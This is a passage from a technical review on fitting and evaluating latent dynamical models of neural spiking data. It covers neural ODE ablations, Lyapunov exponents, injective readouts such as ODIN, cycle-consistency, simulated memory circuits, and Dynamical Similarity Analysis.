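zₜ = zₜ₋₁ + 0.1 × network(zₜ₋₁)

This version performed about as well as the original, so the advantage did not come from continuous time. Removing the first term on the right, called a skip connection, made the fit much worse, because the network then had to compute each new state from scratch instead of a small change to the old one. Replacing the multilayer network with a single layer worsened the fit by a similar amount. Training on gradually longer stretches of each segment made only a small difference.

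*Generalized Teacher Forcing for Learning Chaotic Dynamics* (Hess, Monfared and colleagues, 2023) provides some independent support. Its recurrent network also works in discrete steps, and each update adds a scaled copy of the previous state to the output of a network with a hidden layer. This combination is close to the one that mattered in the ablations. The recurrent network reconstructed chaotic systems with no more latent dimensions than the systems had.

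The ablations measured only Rate R², on the grounds that State R² matters only once a model fits well. They therefore show which features let a model fit in three dimensions, but not whether those features also discourage latent activity that the true system lacks when a model has more dimensions than it needs. The extra oscillations of the ten-dimensional neural ODEs suggest that the features don't prevent such activity.

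### Why step-by-step comparison breaks down

Rate R² and State R² both compare the model with the truth at matching time steps. In a chaotic system this works only for a while, because the distance between two nearby trajectories grows on average like exp(λ₁t), where λ₁ is the largest Lyapunov exponent. For the Lorenz system λ₁ is about 0.9, so an error of 0.001 grows a thousandfold in ln(1000)/0.9 ≈ 7.7 time units. The 2022 scores avoid this problem because the segments are short and the encoder sets a new initial state for each one, but they test a model over only one or two cycles.

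Over a long run, squared error can even be lower for the worse model. Suppose an observed variable has variance σ², and a perfect model starts from a slightly wrong state. Once its trajectory has lost all correlation with the true one, the average squared difference is σ² + σ² = 2σ². A model that always outputs the mean has an error of only σ². The perfect model therefore has an R² of −1, compared with 0 for the constant model.

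Koppe, Toutounji and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying nonlinear dynamical systems via generative recurrent neural networks*, compare two networks trained on Lorenz data. The network that reproduced the chaotic attractor had a mean squared error of 2.48, while the one that settled into a simple repeating loop had a lower error of 1.4.

Chaos also interferes with training. As Hess and colleagues explain, the gradient for a recurrent network contains a product of Jacobians, one per time step, and the same product defines the largest Lyapunov exponent. A network that has correctly become chaotic therefore has gradients that grow exponentially with sequence length. They address this by pulling the network's state partway toward a state estimated from the data at each training step, and they prove that a suitable strength of pull keeps the gradients bounded.

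### Comparing long-run behavior

Researchers in dynamical systems reconstruction try to learn a system's rules from time series. They let the trained model run freely for a long time, then compare properties that don't depend on the exact starting state.

One such property is the distribution of visited states. Koppe and colleagues divide the observation space into boxes and compute a Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of pₖ ln(pₖ/qₖ) over all boxes, where pₖ is the share of time the true system spends in box k and qₖ is the model's share. A perfect match gives 0. If each wing of the Lorenz attractor is one box, and the true system spends half its time in each while a model splits its time 90 to 10, the divergence is 0.51. In their tests on short, noisy Lorenz recordings, 15% to 35% of the fitted networks reproduced the butterfly shape, depending on the number of latent dimensions. The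 divergence correlated only weakly with the likelihood (r = −0.27), so likelihood was a poor guide to which networks had succeeded.

The power spectrum adds information about timing because it measures how strongly the activity oscillates at each frequency. *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems* (2026) compares smoothed spectra using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical spectra and 1 for spectra with no overlap. It uses runs of 10,000 steps because both this measure and the state distribution require runs long enough for the model to trace out its attractor.

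Lyapunov exponents describe how the system responds to small disturbances. A system has one exponent per dimension, and Williams, Kutz and Manohar (2026), in *Replicating chaotic dynamics from sparse sensors with recurrent latent states*, set out the standard way to compute them:

1. Start with a set of tiny displacements at right angles to one another.
2. Multiply them by the Jacobian at each step along a long trajectory.
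3. Every so often, make them perpendicular again (by a QR decomposition), so that they don't all line up with the fastest-growing direction. Record how much each one has stretched or shrunk.
4. Average the logarithms of these factors over time. Each average is one exponent.

A positive Lyapunov exponent means the system is chaotic, and negative exponents measure how quickly trajectories return to the attractor after being pushed off it. Smooth, invertible changes of coordinates don't change the exponents, even when they are nonlinear and lower State R², as ẑ = z + z³ does.

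Pathak, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *Using Machine Learning to Replicate Chaotic Attractors and Calculate Lyapunov Exponents*, trained two networks on Lorenz data. The networks differed only in a setting that scales the strength of their internal connections. Both made good short-term forecasts, but later one kept producing Lorenz-like activity while the other fell into what looked like a periodic orbit.

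| Exponent | True Lorenz system | Network with correct long-run behavior | Network with wrong long-run behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Second | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.1 |
| Third | −14.6 | −10.5 | −9.9 |

The failure is obvious from the largest Lyapunov exponent, but the third exponent is wrong even for the good network. Pathak and colleagues point out that the Lorenz attractor is almost a flat sheet, with a fractal dimension of 2.06. The evidence for the third exponent, which is strongly negative, lies in the sheet's very fine layering, and a network can miss this layering while reproducing the overall shape.

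Accurate rules on the attractor do not guarantee correct long-run behavior either. Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024), in *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, trained neural ODEs on the Lorenz system. One had an average error below 5% in its vector field at 8,000 test points on the attractor, but still produced trajectories unlike the true ones when run freely. Its largest Lyapunov exponent was about right, but its negative one was wrong. When Park and colleagues also trained the network to match the true Jacobians, the combined error in the exponents fell from 9.7 to 0.01. The original model's error was therefore in how the vector field changed from point to point, which determines what happens to a state that drifts slightly off the attractor. Their fix requires derivatives of the true system, which a brain recording doesn't supply.

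Williams and colleagues tested models on a larger system, the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes chaotic waves. In the harder of two settings, an autoencoder that received all 128 points of the wave reconstructed it about six times more accurately than a recurrent encoder that received only 25, but forecasts based on the recurrent encoder's latent state were better. The recurrent model's leading exponents also closely matched the true ones, after the researchers added one zero exponent to the model's list. The researchers call such agreement necessary for a correct latent state but not proof of one.

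### What long-run measures cannot detect

Different rules can produce the same long-run statistics. For example, a latent state might move around a circle at constant speed, with one neuron following its horizontal position and another its vertical position. Reversing the direction does not change the distribution of visited states, either neuron's power spectrum, or the Lyapunov exponents. But the neurons then peak in the opposite order, an error that would show up in Rate R².

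Matching the distribution of states is an especially weak test by itself. Botvinick-Greenhouse, Martin and Yang (2024), in *Invariant Measures in Time-Delay Coordinates for Unique Dynamical System Identification*, trained a network to leave the distribution of Lorenz states unchanged from one step to the next. It learned the identity map, which meets this goal because points that never move keep the same distribution. The researchers then used the distribution of short sequences, such as a variable's value now, one step ago and two steps ago. They proved that, for almost any choice of measured variable, two systems with matching distributions of long enough sequences are the same on the attractor up to a continuous change of coordinates.

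When a system has several attractors, a model can also miss one of them. In the one-bit memory circuit, a model fitted only to trials that end in the positive memory could match every long-run property of those trials and have no negative memory. Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, therefore average the error over starting states from the whole space. They prove that a missing attractor then adds an error proportional to the size of its basin of attraction, the set of starting states that lead to it. Computing this average requires running the true system from any chosen state, so the method works only in simulation.

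Noise makes distances between distributions hard to interpret. Capobianco, Chialva and Rotstein (2026), in *Data-Based Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, compared one run of a noisy Lorenz system with 25 more runs of the same system from the same starting state. Some of the distances were close to zero and others were twice the average. A fixed cutoff for a "good" distance would have rejected some of these runs, even though a perfect model generated them. They propose generating many runs from the model being evaluated and checking whether the recorded run would look typical among them.

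Finally, long-run measures can miss the error that State R² was designed to detect. Researchers usually compute the state distribution and power spectrum from a model's output, so latent activity that doesn't affect the output changes neither. Lyapunov exponents do come from the latent dynamics, and each latent dimension that the true system lacks adds one exponent, but researchers usually compare only the largest few. Williams and colleagues compared 9 in one setting and 12 in the other, although their much larger network had as many exponents as units. The extra attracting directions of the large GRUs would add negative exponents, and this practice would leave out the strongly negative ones.

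## Why models invent latent activity: readouts that ignore part of the state

The large GRUs could follow long approach paths in latent space and still predict firing rates accurately because their readout hid most of that movement. A linear readout completely hides any movement within its null space, the set of directions in which the latent state can change without changing a predicted rate. Take a readout from three latent variables to the log rates of two neurons:

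log n̂₁ = ẑ₁ + ẑ₃

log n̂₂ = ẑ₂ + ẑ₃

Adding any multiple of v = (1, 1, −1) to the latent state leaves both log rates unchanged, since 1 − 1 = 0. For example, (1, 0, 0) and (6, 5, −5) both give log rates of (1, 0), so the readout is not injective. Every linear readout with more latent variables than neurons has a null space. Most models have fewer latent variables than neurons, but training can still produce a null space by giving some combination of latent variables no weight.

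### How hidden activity improves the fit

Activity in the null space doesn't change the current rates, but it can change later ones, because the dynamics act on the whole latent state. Any state in the example can be written as (a, b, 0) + hv, where a and b are the two log rates and h is the hidden part. Suppose the first neuron's true log rate follows the rule a → a/(1 + a), which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, while the second stays at 0. A model that simply halves a at each step is right once and then falls too fast. Using the hidden direction improves it:

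aₜ₊₁ = aₜ/2 + hₜ

hₜ₊₁ = aₜ/12

| Step | True log rate | Model without h | Model with h | Hidden activity h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.333 | 0.042 |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.208 | 0.028 |

The true system has no variable corresponding to h, and the best affine map from the true log rate explains only 24% of the variance of h over these steps. But removing h makes the predictions worse, so maximum-likelihood training tends to keep it. A model that had learned the true rule would predict just as well without h. Hidden activity helps when the visible part of the dynamics is imperfect, which is the case in any model trained on limited, noisy data.

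In 2023, Versteeg and colleagues found signs of this in neural ODEs with linear readouts. They trained the models on spikes from 12 simulated neurons whose log rates were linear in the state of the three-variable Arneodo system, and then examined the singular values of each readout matrix. These are the factors by which the readout stretches or shrinks perpendicular directions of the latent space, and a singular value of zero marks a null direction. Dividing the singular values by their sum gives shares pₖ, from which they computed

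effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ)

The models that fit best had more than three latent dimensions, but their effective rank never exceeded 4. It averaged 3.74 for the ten-dimensional models, whereas ten equal singular values would give an effective rank of 10.

The paper concludes that about six of the ten dimensions had no effect on the predicted log rates. This is slightly too strong, because three singular values of 1 and seven of 0.03 would also give an effective rank of about 4, even though every direction would have some effect. Still, the extra dimensions improved the fit while contributing very little to the rates directly, as we would expect if the null-space explanation is right.

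### When the readout is too simple

A linear readout can also lead to extra dimensions without any null space. Suppose the true state is a single number z that halves at each step, and two neurons have log rates z and z². As z changes, the pair of log rates traces a parabola. A linear readout from one latent variable can only trace a straight line, so fitting the parabola requires a second variable. The latent state (z, z²) reproduces both log rates exactly, with the first variable halving and the second falling to a quarter of its value at each step. An analyst would then report two decay processes, although the true system has only one.

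A multilayer network can apply a nonlinear map to the latent state, so it needs only one variable here. However, it can also map different states to the same rates. For example, its units commonly output zero for every negative input, so such a unit outputs zero for both −1 and −5. A readout that is both flexible and injective would help.

### ODIN's readout

Versteeg and colleagues built such a model in 2023 and called it ODIN, for Ordinary Differential equations autoencoder with Injective Nonlinear readout. It is a sequential autoencoder with neural ODE dynamics. Its readout, called Flow, turns D̂ latent variables into the rates of N neurons in three stages:

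1. Append N − D̂ zeros to the latent state, so that it has one entry per neuron. This is the initial guess x₀ at the log rates.
2. Refine the guess 20 times by xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + 0.1 × network(xₖ), using the same small network each time.
3. Exponentiate x₂₀ to get the rates.

Adding zeros and taking the exponential lose no information, so only the refinement steps could merge two states. A step merges x and x′ if the network's outputs for them differ by just enough to cancel the difference between x and x′. If network(x) were −10x, a single step would send every point to zero. Steps can't merge states if 0.1 × network has a Lipschitz constant below 1, which means the scaled outputs for two points are always closer together than the points.

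ODIN keeps the steps small but doesn't enforce this bound, so its readout is only approximately injective. According to the paper, limiting the network's weights would guarantee injectivity, as would replacing the fixed steps with a variable-step solver that keeps trajectories from crossing.

ODIN also runs the refinement backwards to convert the encoder's output into an initial latent state. Each backward step subtracts 0.1 × network(xₖ) from xₖ, and after the last step ODIN trims off the padded entries. This is another approximation, since an exact reversal would subtract 0.1 times the network's output at the earlier point, xₖ₋₁. For example, if network(x) = x, a forward step takes 1 to 1.1, and a backward step then takes 1.1 to 0.99. Twenty steps forward and twenty back would take 1 to 0.82. The trained models did much better, with an R² between the original and recovered latent states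 of 0.997 for three latent dimensions and 0.988 for ten.

With an injective readout, the hidden variable h in the table would change the firing rates at the current step, and the resulting error would count against the benefit of h at the next step. Injectivity doesn't remove surplus latent dimensions, but it discourages the model from filling them with activity that the data don't support.

### The test on a curved Arneodo system

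To test the readout, Versteeg and colleagues embedded the Arneodo system nonlinearly in the activity of 12 neurons. Each neuron's firing rate was a random weighted sum of the three true variables, standardized and then passed through an S-shaped curve. The curves ranged from almost straight to almost a step. They then trained neural ODEs with a linear, multilayer or Flow readout at five latent sizes, using five random starts for each combination, for a total of 75 models.

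With three latent dimensions, the true number, the average State R² was 0.70 for the linear readout, 0.89 for the multilayer one and 0.93 for ODIN. The multilayer model and ODIN also had similar Rate R². Models with linear readouts needed many more dimensions to reach their best Rate R², and their State R² didn't match what the other two achieved with three dimensions at any size tested. The linear models' weaker results are unsurprising, because a linear readout can't represent the S-shaped curves.

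Comparing the multilayer readout with ODIN is more informative, because both can map the latent space nonlinearly. Once the latent size exceeded three, the multilayer models' State R² fell quickly, while ODIN's stayed high. This matters more than the small difference at three dimensions, because a researcher with a brain recording doesn't know the right size and may well choose one that is too large.

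ODIN and the multilayer readout differ in more than injectivity, so the researchers also tested an invertible neural network, which is injective but built quite differently. Its Rate R² and State R² were similar to ODIN's, and its State R² also stayed stable as the latent size grew. Injectivity is therefore the most likely explanation. The researchers preferred Flow because an invertible network's hidden layers must be as wide as the number of recorded neurons, so its capacity depends on how many neurons were recorded.

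They also varied the size of the readout network and the penalty on large weights. No setting gave an ODIN model with a good fit and poor latent recovery, but a good fit did not guarantee good recovery in the multilayer models. A stronger weight penalty tended to worsen the multilayer models' latent recovery, so ordinary regularization did not make up for the lack of injectivity.

The fixed-point results provide weaker evidence about injectivity. With three latent dimensions, ODIN and the linear-readout model both found three fixed points in roughly the right places. ODIN also matched the eigenvalues at all three, while the linear-readout model missed the rotation around the central one. But the multilayer model did about as well as ODIN, so this result shows the benefit of a nonlinear readout rather than of injectivity. The published comparison covers only models with the correct number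 of latent dimensions, so it does not show whether ODIN adds spurious fixed points when it has too many.

These results all come from one simulated system, which the researchers chose partly because its trajectories sample the regions around its fixed points well. The system receives no inputs, and ODIN cannot infer them.

### Fewer dimensions on the maze recordings

Versteeg and colleagues then fitted ODIN to MC_Maze, the monkey reaching data, with 137 held-in neurons. Their main text gives 35 held-out neurons, but their supplement lists 45, as do Pei and colleagues. The recordings suit a model without inputs because the monkey planned each reach before moving, and its neural activity during planning largely predicts its activity during movement.

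| Model | Latent dimensions | Co-smoothing (bits per spike) |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 10 | 0.333 |
| Neural ODE with linear readout | 25 | 0.287 |
| AutoLFADS | 10 | 0.237 |
| Gaussian process factor analysis | 10 | 0.204 |

These scores come from 20-millisecond bins, so they aren't directly comparable with the benchmark's own baselines, which use 5-millisecond bins. AutoLFADS scored higher than ODIN when AutoLFADS had 100 latent dimensions. Its low score with ten partly reflects limited capacity, because the researchers gave its recurrent network only as many units as latent dimensions. The neural ODE with a linear readout is a fairer comparison, and ODIN beat it using fewer than half as many dimensions.

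The result shows that ten latent dimensions are enough for a fit of this quality if the readout can be nonlinear, but not that ODIN found the monkey's hidden system or that this system has ten dimensions. The multilayer model fit about as well as ODIN, so the score could not have revealed invented activity in either of them. A quick look at the latent states would not have revealed it either, because plots of the three largest principal components showed no obvious difference between ODIN and the linear-readout model.

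Low dimension doesn't prove that a model is correct either, since a flexible readout can produce patterns that the dynamics should generate. In an extreme case, a single latent number could encode both which of the 108 maze configurations the monkey faces and how much time has passed. The dynamics would only need to advance the number at constant speed, and a complex enough readout would turn it into the average firing rates for every configuration. That readout could even be injective, as long as its path through the space of firing rates never crossed itself.

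### Cycle-consistency

If hidden latent activity is the problem, a researcher can look for it without knowing the true system, by testing how well the model's latent states can be recovered from its own predicted rates. The 2026 toolkit of Versteeg and colleagues computes this cycle-consistency as follows:

1. Use principal component analysis to sort the dimensions of the latent states, and of the predicted log rates, by variance.
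2. Fit a linear map from the latent states to the log rates.
3. Drop the directions of this map that account for less than 1% of the total variance.
4. Invert the rest with a pseudoinverse to get recovered latent states z̃.
5. Score z̃ against the original ẑ with a variance-weighted R².

The model from the worked example of State R² has a correct coordinate z with variance 1 and an invented coordinate w with variance 0.25, which the readout ignores. Inverting the readout recovers z perfectly and returns 0 for w. Cycle-consistency is therefore 1 − 0.25/1.25 = 0.8, the same as State R², but calculating it doesn't require the true state. As printed, the toolkit's formula also multiplies each squared error by that coordinate's variance, which would raise the score to 0.94 and make weak invented activity even harder to notice. In trained models the two scores agree less closely, though they rose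 and fell together across 35 models of a simulated memory circuit.

Step 3 is necessary because predicted rates contain no noise. Suppose a second neuron's true rate is constant, but the model gives it a log rate of 0.05w. Dividing by 0.05 would recover w exactly, so the score would be 1 even though w barely affects the rates. The 1% cutoff drops this direction, and the score remains 0.8.

The linear version assumes that log rates are linear in the latent state, which isn't true of ODIN. For nonlinear readouts, the toolkit includes the version that Versteeg and colleagues introduced in 2023. It trains a separate neural network to predict the latent states from the log rates and reports the R² of the predictions. It then adds random noise to the log rates and checks how far the score falls, where the linear version uses a cutoff. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, the recovered w in the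 example above would be off by about 0.1/0.05 = 2, four times the size of w. In the Arneodo experiment, ten-dimensional ODIN models scored higher than multilayer ones when no noise was added, and their scores fell less when it was.

### What cycle-consistency can miss

A high cycle-consistency score doesn't rule out invented activity. Versteeg and colleagues call injectivity "necessary but not sufficient", because an invented feature can change the rates too little for spike-based scores to detect. If the second neuron's log rate were 0.3w instead of 0.05w, the direction would pass the cutoff and cycle-consistency would rise to 1, although w would still be spurious. The error in that neuron's log rate would be only ±0.15, which would lower its score by about 0.016 bits per spike and leave the other neurons' scores unchanged.

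The nonlinear version can also miss a latent dimension that the readout ignores, if that dimension is a function of the ones the readout uses. The earlier model with latent state (z, z²) and a readout that uses only z had a State R² of 1/3, but its nonlinear score is 1 because a network can easily compute z² from the log rates. This is possible because the readout is injective on the parabola that the trajectories occupy, even though it is not injective on the full latent plane.

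A low cycle-consistency score doesn't prove that a model has invented latent activity, because the true system may contain a variable that the recorded neurons don't reflect at the time. For example, the true state might move around a circle while the only recorded neuron follows its horizontal position. A correct model must also include the vertical position, because the horizontal position alone doesn't determine which way the state is moving. Its State R² would be 1 and its linear cycle-consistency 0.5. This situation is less likely when the recorded population is larger and more varied, but assuming an injective readout means assuming that it never happens.

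Some of these metrics may also be less reliable for large models. A Princeton thesis, *A Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark extended to Neural ODE Models of Perceptual Decision-Making*, tested them on models of a decision-making task. It found that Rate R² was robust across models, but that State R² and cycle-consistency were reliable for low-dimensional ones.

Dabholkar and Barak's few-shot co-smoothing can detect some of the activity that cycle-consistency misses, because it doesn't depend on the model's own readout. The researcher freezes the trained model, uses only k trials to fit a new readout to neurons set aside for this step, and scores its predictions on test trials. Superfluous latent activity makes the new readout harder to estimate. In their simplest example, a neuron has the same chance of spiking at two time steps. A good model uses one state for both steps, so the readout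 can estimate that chance from 2k observations. A bad model uses a separate state for each step, which leaves only k observations per state and raises the expected loss in log-likelihood from about 1/(2k) to about 1/k.

Among the hidden Markov models with near-best co-smoothing, those with higher six-trial scores had less latent activity that the true system couldn't explain. The difference shrinks as the number of trials, k, grows, but a very small k makes the scores so noisy that they have to be averaged over many random sets of trials.

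## Simulated memory circuits: fit improves while state recovery declines

Brain circuits constantly receive inputs and turn them into something useful, such as a memory or a movement, but the chaotic systems in the 2022 and 2023 experiments run on their own and perform no task. For their October 2026 toolkit, Versteeg and colleagues therefore trained artificial networks to perform tasks and took the ground truth from those networks.

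The February 2025 preprint, *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*, called chaotic attractors "poor proxies" for neural circuits. The published paper softens this view, treating the two kinds of test system as complementary and adding a task whose solution is close to chaotic. It also drops "benchmark" from the title and warns that a single score can lead researchers to focus on improving the score and neglect the circuit.

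### From a task to simulated spikes

Nobody writes down the equations of the true system in this approach. Training finds them, in three stages:

1. Train a recurrent network to turn given inputs into the outputs that the task requires.
2. Run the trained network on many trials and record its hidden units. Pick some of the units, scale their activity, convert it to firing rates and draw Poisson spikes. Most of the datasets have fewer than 100 simulated neurons, similar to a recording from an electrode array.
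3. Fit a second model to the spikes, as if they came from a brain. It reads the held-in neurons, predicts all of them, and is scored on validation trials.

The researcher knows the first network completely, including the task it was trained to do. The network may still solve that task differently from an animal, so a good result shows that a fitting method works on this kind of system, but not how brains solve the task. Versteeg and colleagues also caution that simulation choices can strongly affect which models do best.

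Two of the toolkit's five tasks are the memory tasks described below. In the other three, the network performs 15 small cognitive tasks, steers a simulated arm, or compares two cues separated by a delay.

### Three bits and a cube

The three-bit flip-flop extends the one-bit circuit from the first section. The network has three noisy input channels, each carrying occasional positive or negative pulses, and must continuously output the sign of the latest pulse on each channel. It therefore has eight possible memories, one for each combination of signs.

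The simplest system that does this is three copies of a one-bit circuit:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ − xᵢ³ + uᵢ, for i = 1, 2, 3

Between pulses, each variable stands still at −1, 0 or 1. The slope of x − x³ is 1 − 3x², which is −2 at the outer points (a small disturbance dies out) and 1 at zero (it grows). Combining the three variables gives 27 fixed points, arranged on a cube:

| Position on the cube | Number of fixed points | Unstable directions |
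|---|---|---|
| Corner | 8 | 0 |
| Middle of an edge | 12 | 1 |
| Middle of a face | 6 | 2 |
| Center | 1 | 3 |

The corners store the memories. A pulse that changes one bit moves the state along an edge to the next corner. Trained networks typically develop much the same arrangement, with stable points at the corners and unstable ones along the edges. An analyst therefore knows what a correct model should look like, which makes the task a good first test.

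A linear model of any size can't solve the flip-flop task. If a linear system has an isolated fixed point, it has only one, so it can't store eight separate memories that way. It could have a line of resting states, but then pulses would add up. Two positive pulses would move the state twice as far as one, while a flip-flop's state must not change after the second. The toolkit's linear model failed on this task, and Versteeg and colleagues call the failure structural underfitting because no parameter values could have prevented it.

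### Thirty-five fits of the same circuit

Neural ODEs can represent the cube, but the modeler must still choose how many latent dimensions to allow. Versteeg and colleagues trained neural ODEs with 2, 3, 5, 8, 16, 32 and 64 latent dimensions on the same simulated spikes, using five random starts for each size. All 35 models received the true inputs, which removes one source of error in modeling brain recordings.

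The smallest models underfit. A two-dimensional model partly tracked a held-out neuron's firing rate but did much worse than an eight-dimensional one. Some of this underfitting is unavoidable. If the three bits contribute equally to the neurons' log rates and the readout is linear, a model with two latent variables can explain at most two thirds of the variance in the log rates.

State R² doesn't penalize omissions, so a model that stores only two of the bits can still score 1. Rate R² is therefore the better guide at the small end of the range.

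Three dimensions would be enough for the cube, but the preprint reports that a three-dimensional model reconstructed the rates substantially worse than an eight-dimensional one. The task network probably doesn't stay exactly on the cube, because it has many more than three hidden units, and pulses and noise can move its activity in other directions. The true number of dimensions is therefore less clear here than for the Lorenz or Arneodo system.

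At larger sizes, the fit leveled off while State R² kept falling. Versteeg and colleagues illustrated the problem by plotting the eighth principal component of the latent activity in two models. The true state predicted this component well in the eight-dimensional model and poorly in the 32-dimensional one. State R² is weighted by variance, so its drop means that the unexplained activity in the extra dimensions together made up a noticeable share of the total variance.

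Rate R² and State R² both require ground truth, which a researcher with a brain recording would not have. Across the 35 models, however, co-smoothing had a strong linear relationship with Rate R², and cycle-consistency (how well the latent states can be recovered from the model's own predicted rates) had one with State R². Plotting co-smoothing against cycle-consistency showed the same pattern as plotting Rate R² against State R², with underfitting at one end and invented features at the other. The practical advice would be to stop adding dimensions once co-smoothing levels off, and to be suspicious if cycle-consistency is already dropping.

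I would not lean on the second correlation too heavily.

This comparison covers models whose sizes differ by a factor of 32, and size drives both scores, so it does not show that cycle-consistency could pick the better of two models of the same size. Versteeg and colleagues point out that regularization and training time can also determine whether a flexible model underfits or adds features the true system lacks, so eight dimensions is not a general recommendation. The overall pattern did recur on the toolkit's other tasks.

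### Wasserstein distance and the largest Lyapunov exponent

The toolkit also applies two measures from research on chaotic systems. One is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance you would have to move one distribution's values to turn it into another. If the recorded values are 0, 0, 1, 1 and the model's are 0, 0, 0, 1, a quarter of the values must move by 1, so the distance is 0.25. The toolkit projects recorded and predicted activity onto the principal components of the recorded activity, computes this distance for each component, divides it by the range of the recorded values, and averages the results.

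Across the 35 models, the Wasserstein distance generally tracked fit quality but did not detect the invented features, as expected, because it compares only observable activity.

The largest Lyapunov exponent of the latent dynamics was closest to the task network's in models with 8 to 16 dimensions, where the fit had leveled off and State R² was starting to fall. This agreement is useful because the exponent is computed without aligning states.

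However, comparing the largest exponents is a narrow test, and it requires access to the true network. In a circuit that settles at stable points, the largest exponent describes the disturbance that fades most slowly. Suppose its true value is −0.05 per time step, and the learned model adds a direction that the true circuit lacks without changing the other exponents. The test misses the added direction if its exponent is −0.2 but detects it if the exponent is −0.01, because only an exponent above −0.05 changes the largest value.

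### Dynamical Similarity Analysis

Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Geometry*, proposed a way to compare more of the dynamics than one exponent. Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA) has three steps:

1. Replace each state by a long vector that also contains earlier states, x(t), x(t−τ), x(t−2τ) and so on. This history can supply missing information. For a point moving steadily around a circle, two successive horizontal positions determine the next one, by the linear rule x(t+1) = 2cos(ω)x(t) − x(t−1), where ω is the angle covered per step.
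2. Reduce these vectors to their main components, rescale the components to equal variance, and fit a matrix A that predicts each vector from the one before. The idea comes from Koopman theory, which describes a nonlinear system exactly by a linear rule acting on functions of its state, though it may need infinitely many functions.
3. Compare the two systems' matrices after the best rotation or reflection C:

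d(A₁, A₂) = min over C of ‖A₁ − CA₂C⁻¹‖

The double bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. The product CA₂C⁻¹ is the change-of-coordinates formula from the first section, except that here C cannot stretch the axes. The third step alone would therefore give a distance of 0.31 instead of 0 between the two descriptions of one linear system in that section's table. The rescaling in the second step fixes this because, once all the components have equal variance, any remaining linear change of coordinates is a rotation or reflection.

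DSA compares how states follow one another, which State R² does not measure. It can also penalize both missing and invented features when applied to latent activity. The toolkit expresses the distance as an angle, from 0 for the most similar systems to π/2 for the least similar.

The original tests included the three-bit flip-flop, on which Ostrow and colleagues trained 240 networks with four architectures and various other settings. A purely geometric comparison grouped the networks by architecture. Under DSA, the distances between networks were close to zero and a classifier could barely tell the architectures apart, which agrees with earlier work that found the same cube of fixed points in all of them.

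It matters more whether DSA can separate systems with different dynamics, since small distances would mean little if it gave them to every pair. This test used three kinds of noisy decision network, with two stable points, a line of stable points, or a single stable point. The researchers chose the inputs so that the average trajectories of all three looked the same. The geometric method couldn't separate them, but a classifier using DSA distances identified the kind of network almost perfectly. The noise made this possible by pushing individual trials off the average path, which revealed how each network responded.

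Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Similarity Analysis Can Identify Compositional Dynamics Developing in RNNs*, independently tested DSA on Lorenz trajectories with added noise. Reducing the noise changed the DSA score by 0.017, compared with 0.039 and 0.045 for two geometric measures. However, of the three measures, DSA was the furthest from zero when the underlying trajectories were identical, so its values are easier to interpret as a ranking of models than as absolute distances.

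A more basic objection is that DSA often responds to nonlinear distortions of the latent space, the curved relabelings that lower State R², although the 2025 preprint assumes it ignores them. Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026) show this in *Beyond DSA*. They took a system whose distance from a resting point shrinks by a fixed factor at each step, and relabeled its states with a smooth, invertible curve. The relabeling left the underlying dynamics unchanged, but the DSA distance, divided by the square root of the matrix size, rose from zero to between 0.5 and 0.8 as the curve became more pronounced. The distance under their own method stayed below about 0.08, but they had given that method a family of curves that included the correct one.

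The opposite error is also possible. For example, two systems might each shift an endless string of symbols by one place at each step, one using two distinct symbols and the other three. Their exact linear descriptions match under a generalized rotation, but no relabeling of states turns one system into the other, because the first has two fixed points (the strings that repeat a single symbol) and the second has three. Godara and colleagues conclude that neither a small nor a large DSA distance shows whether two systems have the same dynamics.

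DSA also ignores inputs. *InputDSA* points out that DSA may therefore classify two similar systems as different just because their inputs differ. This is less of a concern in the 35-model experiment, where the models received the same inputs as the task network.

### A phase code that looked like a rate code

In the toolkit's other memory task, the network receives a steady reference oscillation and then one of two stimuli. It stores the memory of the stimulus in the timing of its own oscillation, which must lag the reference by 0.2π after stimulus A and by 1.2π after stimulus B, a difference of half a cycle.

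A rate code would store the memory in the average firing rate, say 3 spikes per second after A and 1 after B. With a phase code, a neuron might average 2 spikes per second after either. Its rate could be 2 + cos(ωt − φ), where the lag φ differs between A and B. For example, it could fire at 2.8 spikes per second after A and 1.2 after B whenever the reference peaks, with those rates swapped half a cycle later. You can't read the memory from the rate at one moment without knowing the phase of the reference.

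The task follows *Trained recurrent neural networks develop phase-locked limit cycles* (2024), in which Pals, Macke and Barak found that networks trained on such a problem store the memories as stable attractors. These attractors arise from the coupling between the reference and oscillations the network generates. In the toolkit's network, the latent activity traces overlapping rings after the two stimuli.

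Versteeg and colleagues simulated 600 neurons from this network, firing at only about 2 spikes per second, as in recordings from the hippocampus. They then fitted LFADS models of increasing latent size. Rate R² rose from 0.68 to 0.77, while State R² fell from 0.97 to 0.92.

A score of 0.92 is excellent by the usual standards, but the fitted models' latent activity separated the two stimuli, which suggested a rate code. An analyst who trusted the latent states would have been wrong about how the circuit stores memories, and choosing the best-fitting model would have made this error more likely.

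A small calculation shows how this can happen. Let the true state move around a ring of radius 1, (cos θ, sin θ), and let the model add a third coordinate that is 0.3 after stimulus A and −0.3 after B. The ring has a total variance of 1, and the new coordinate has a variance of 0.09. Over complete cycles, the true state can't predict the new coordinate, so State R² is 1/1.09, or 0.92. A plot would show two separate rings, 0.6 apart, for the model and one for the true system. State R² stays high because the added coordinate makes up only 8% of the model's variance, even though it is the only difference between the model's state and the true state.

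A higher score could also be misleading, because State R² would not penalize a model for magnifying a very slight separation between the true rings. The analyst needs to know whether the mismatch lies in the feature they want to interpret, and a share of total variance can't show that.

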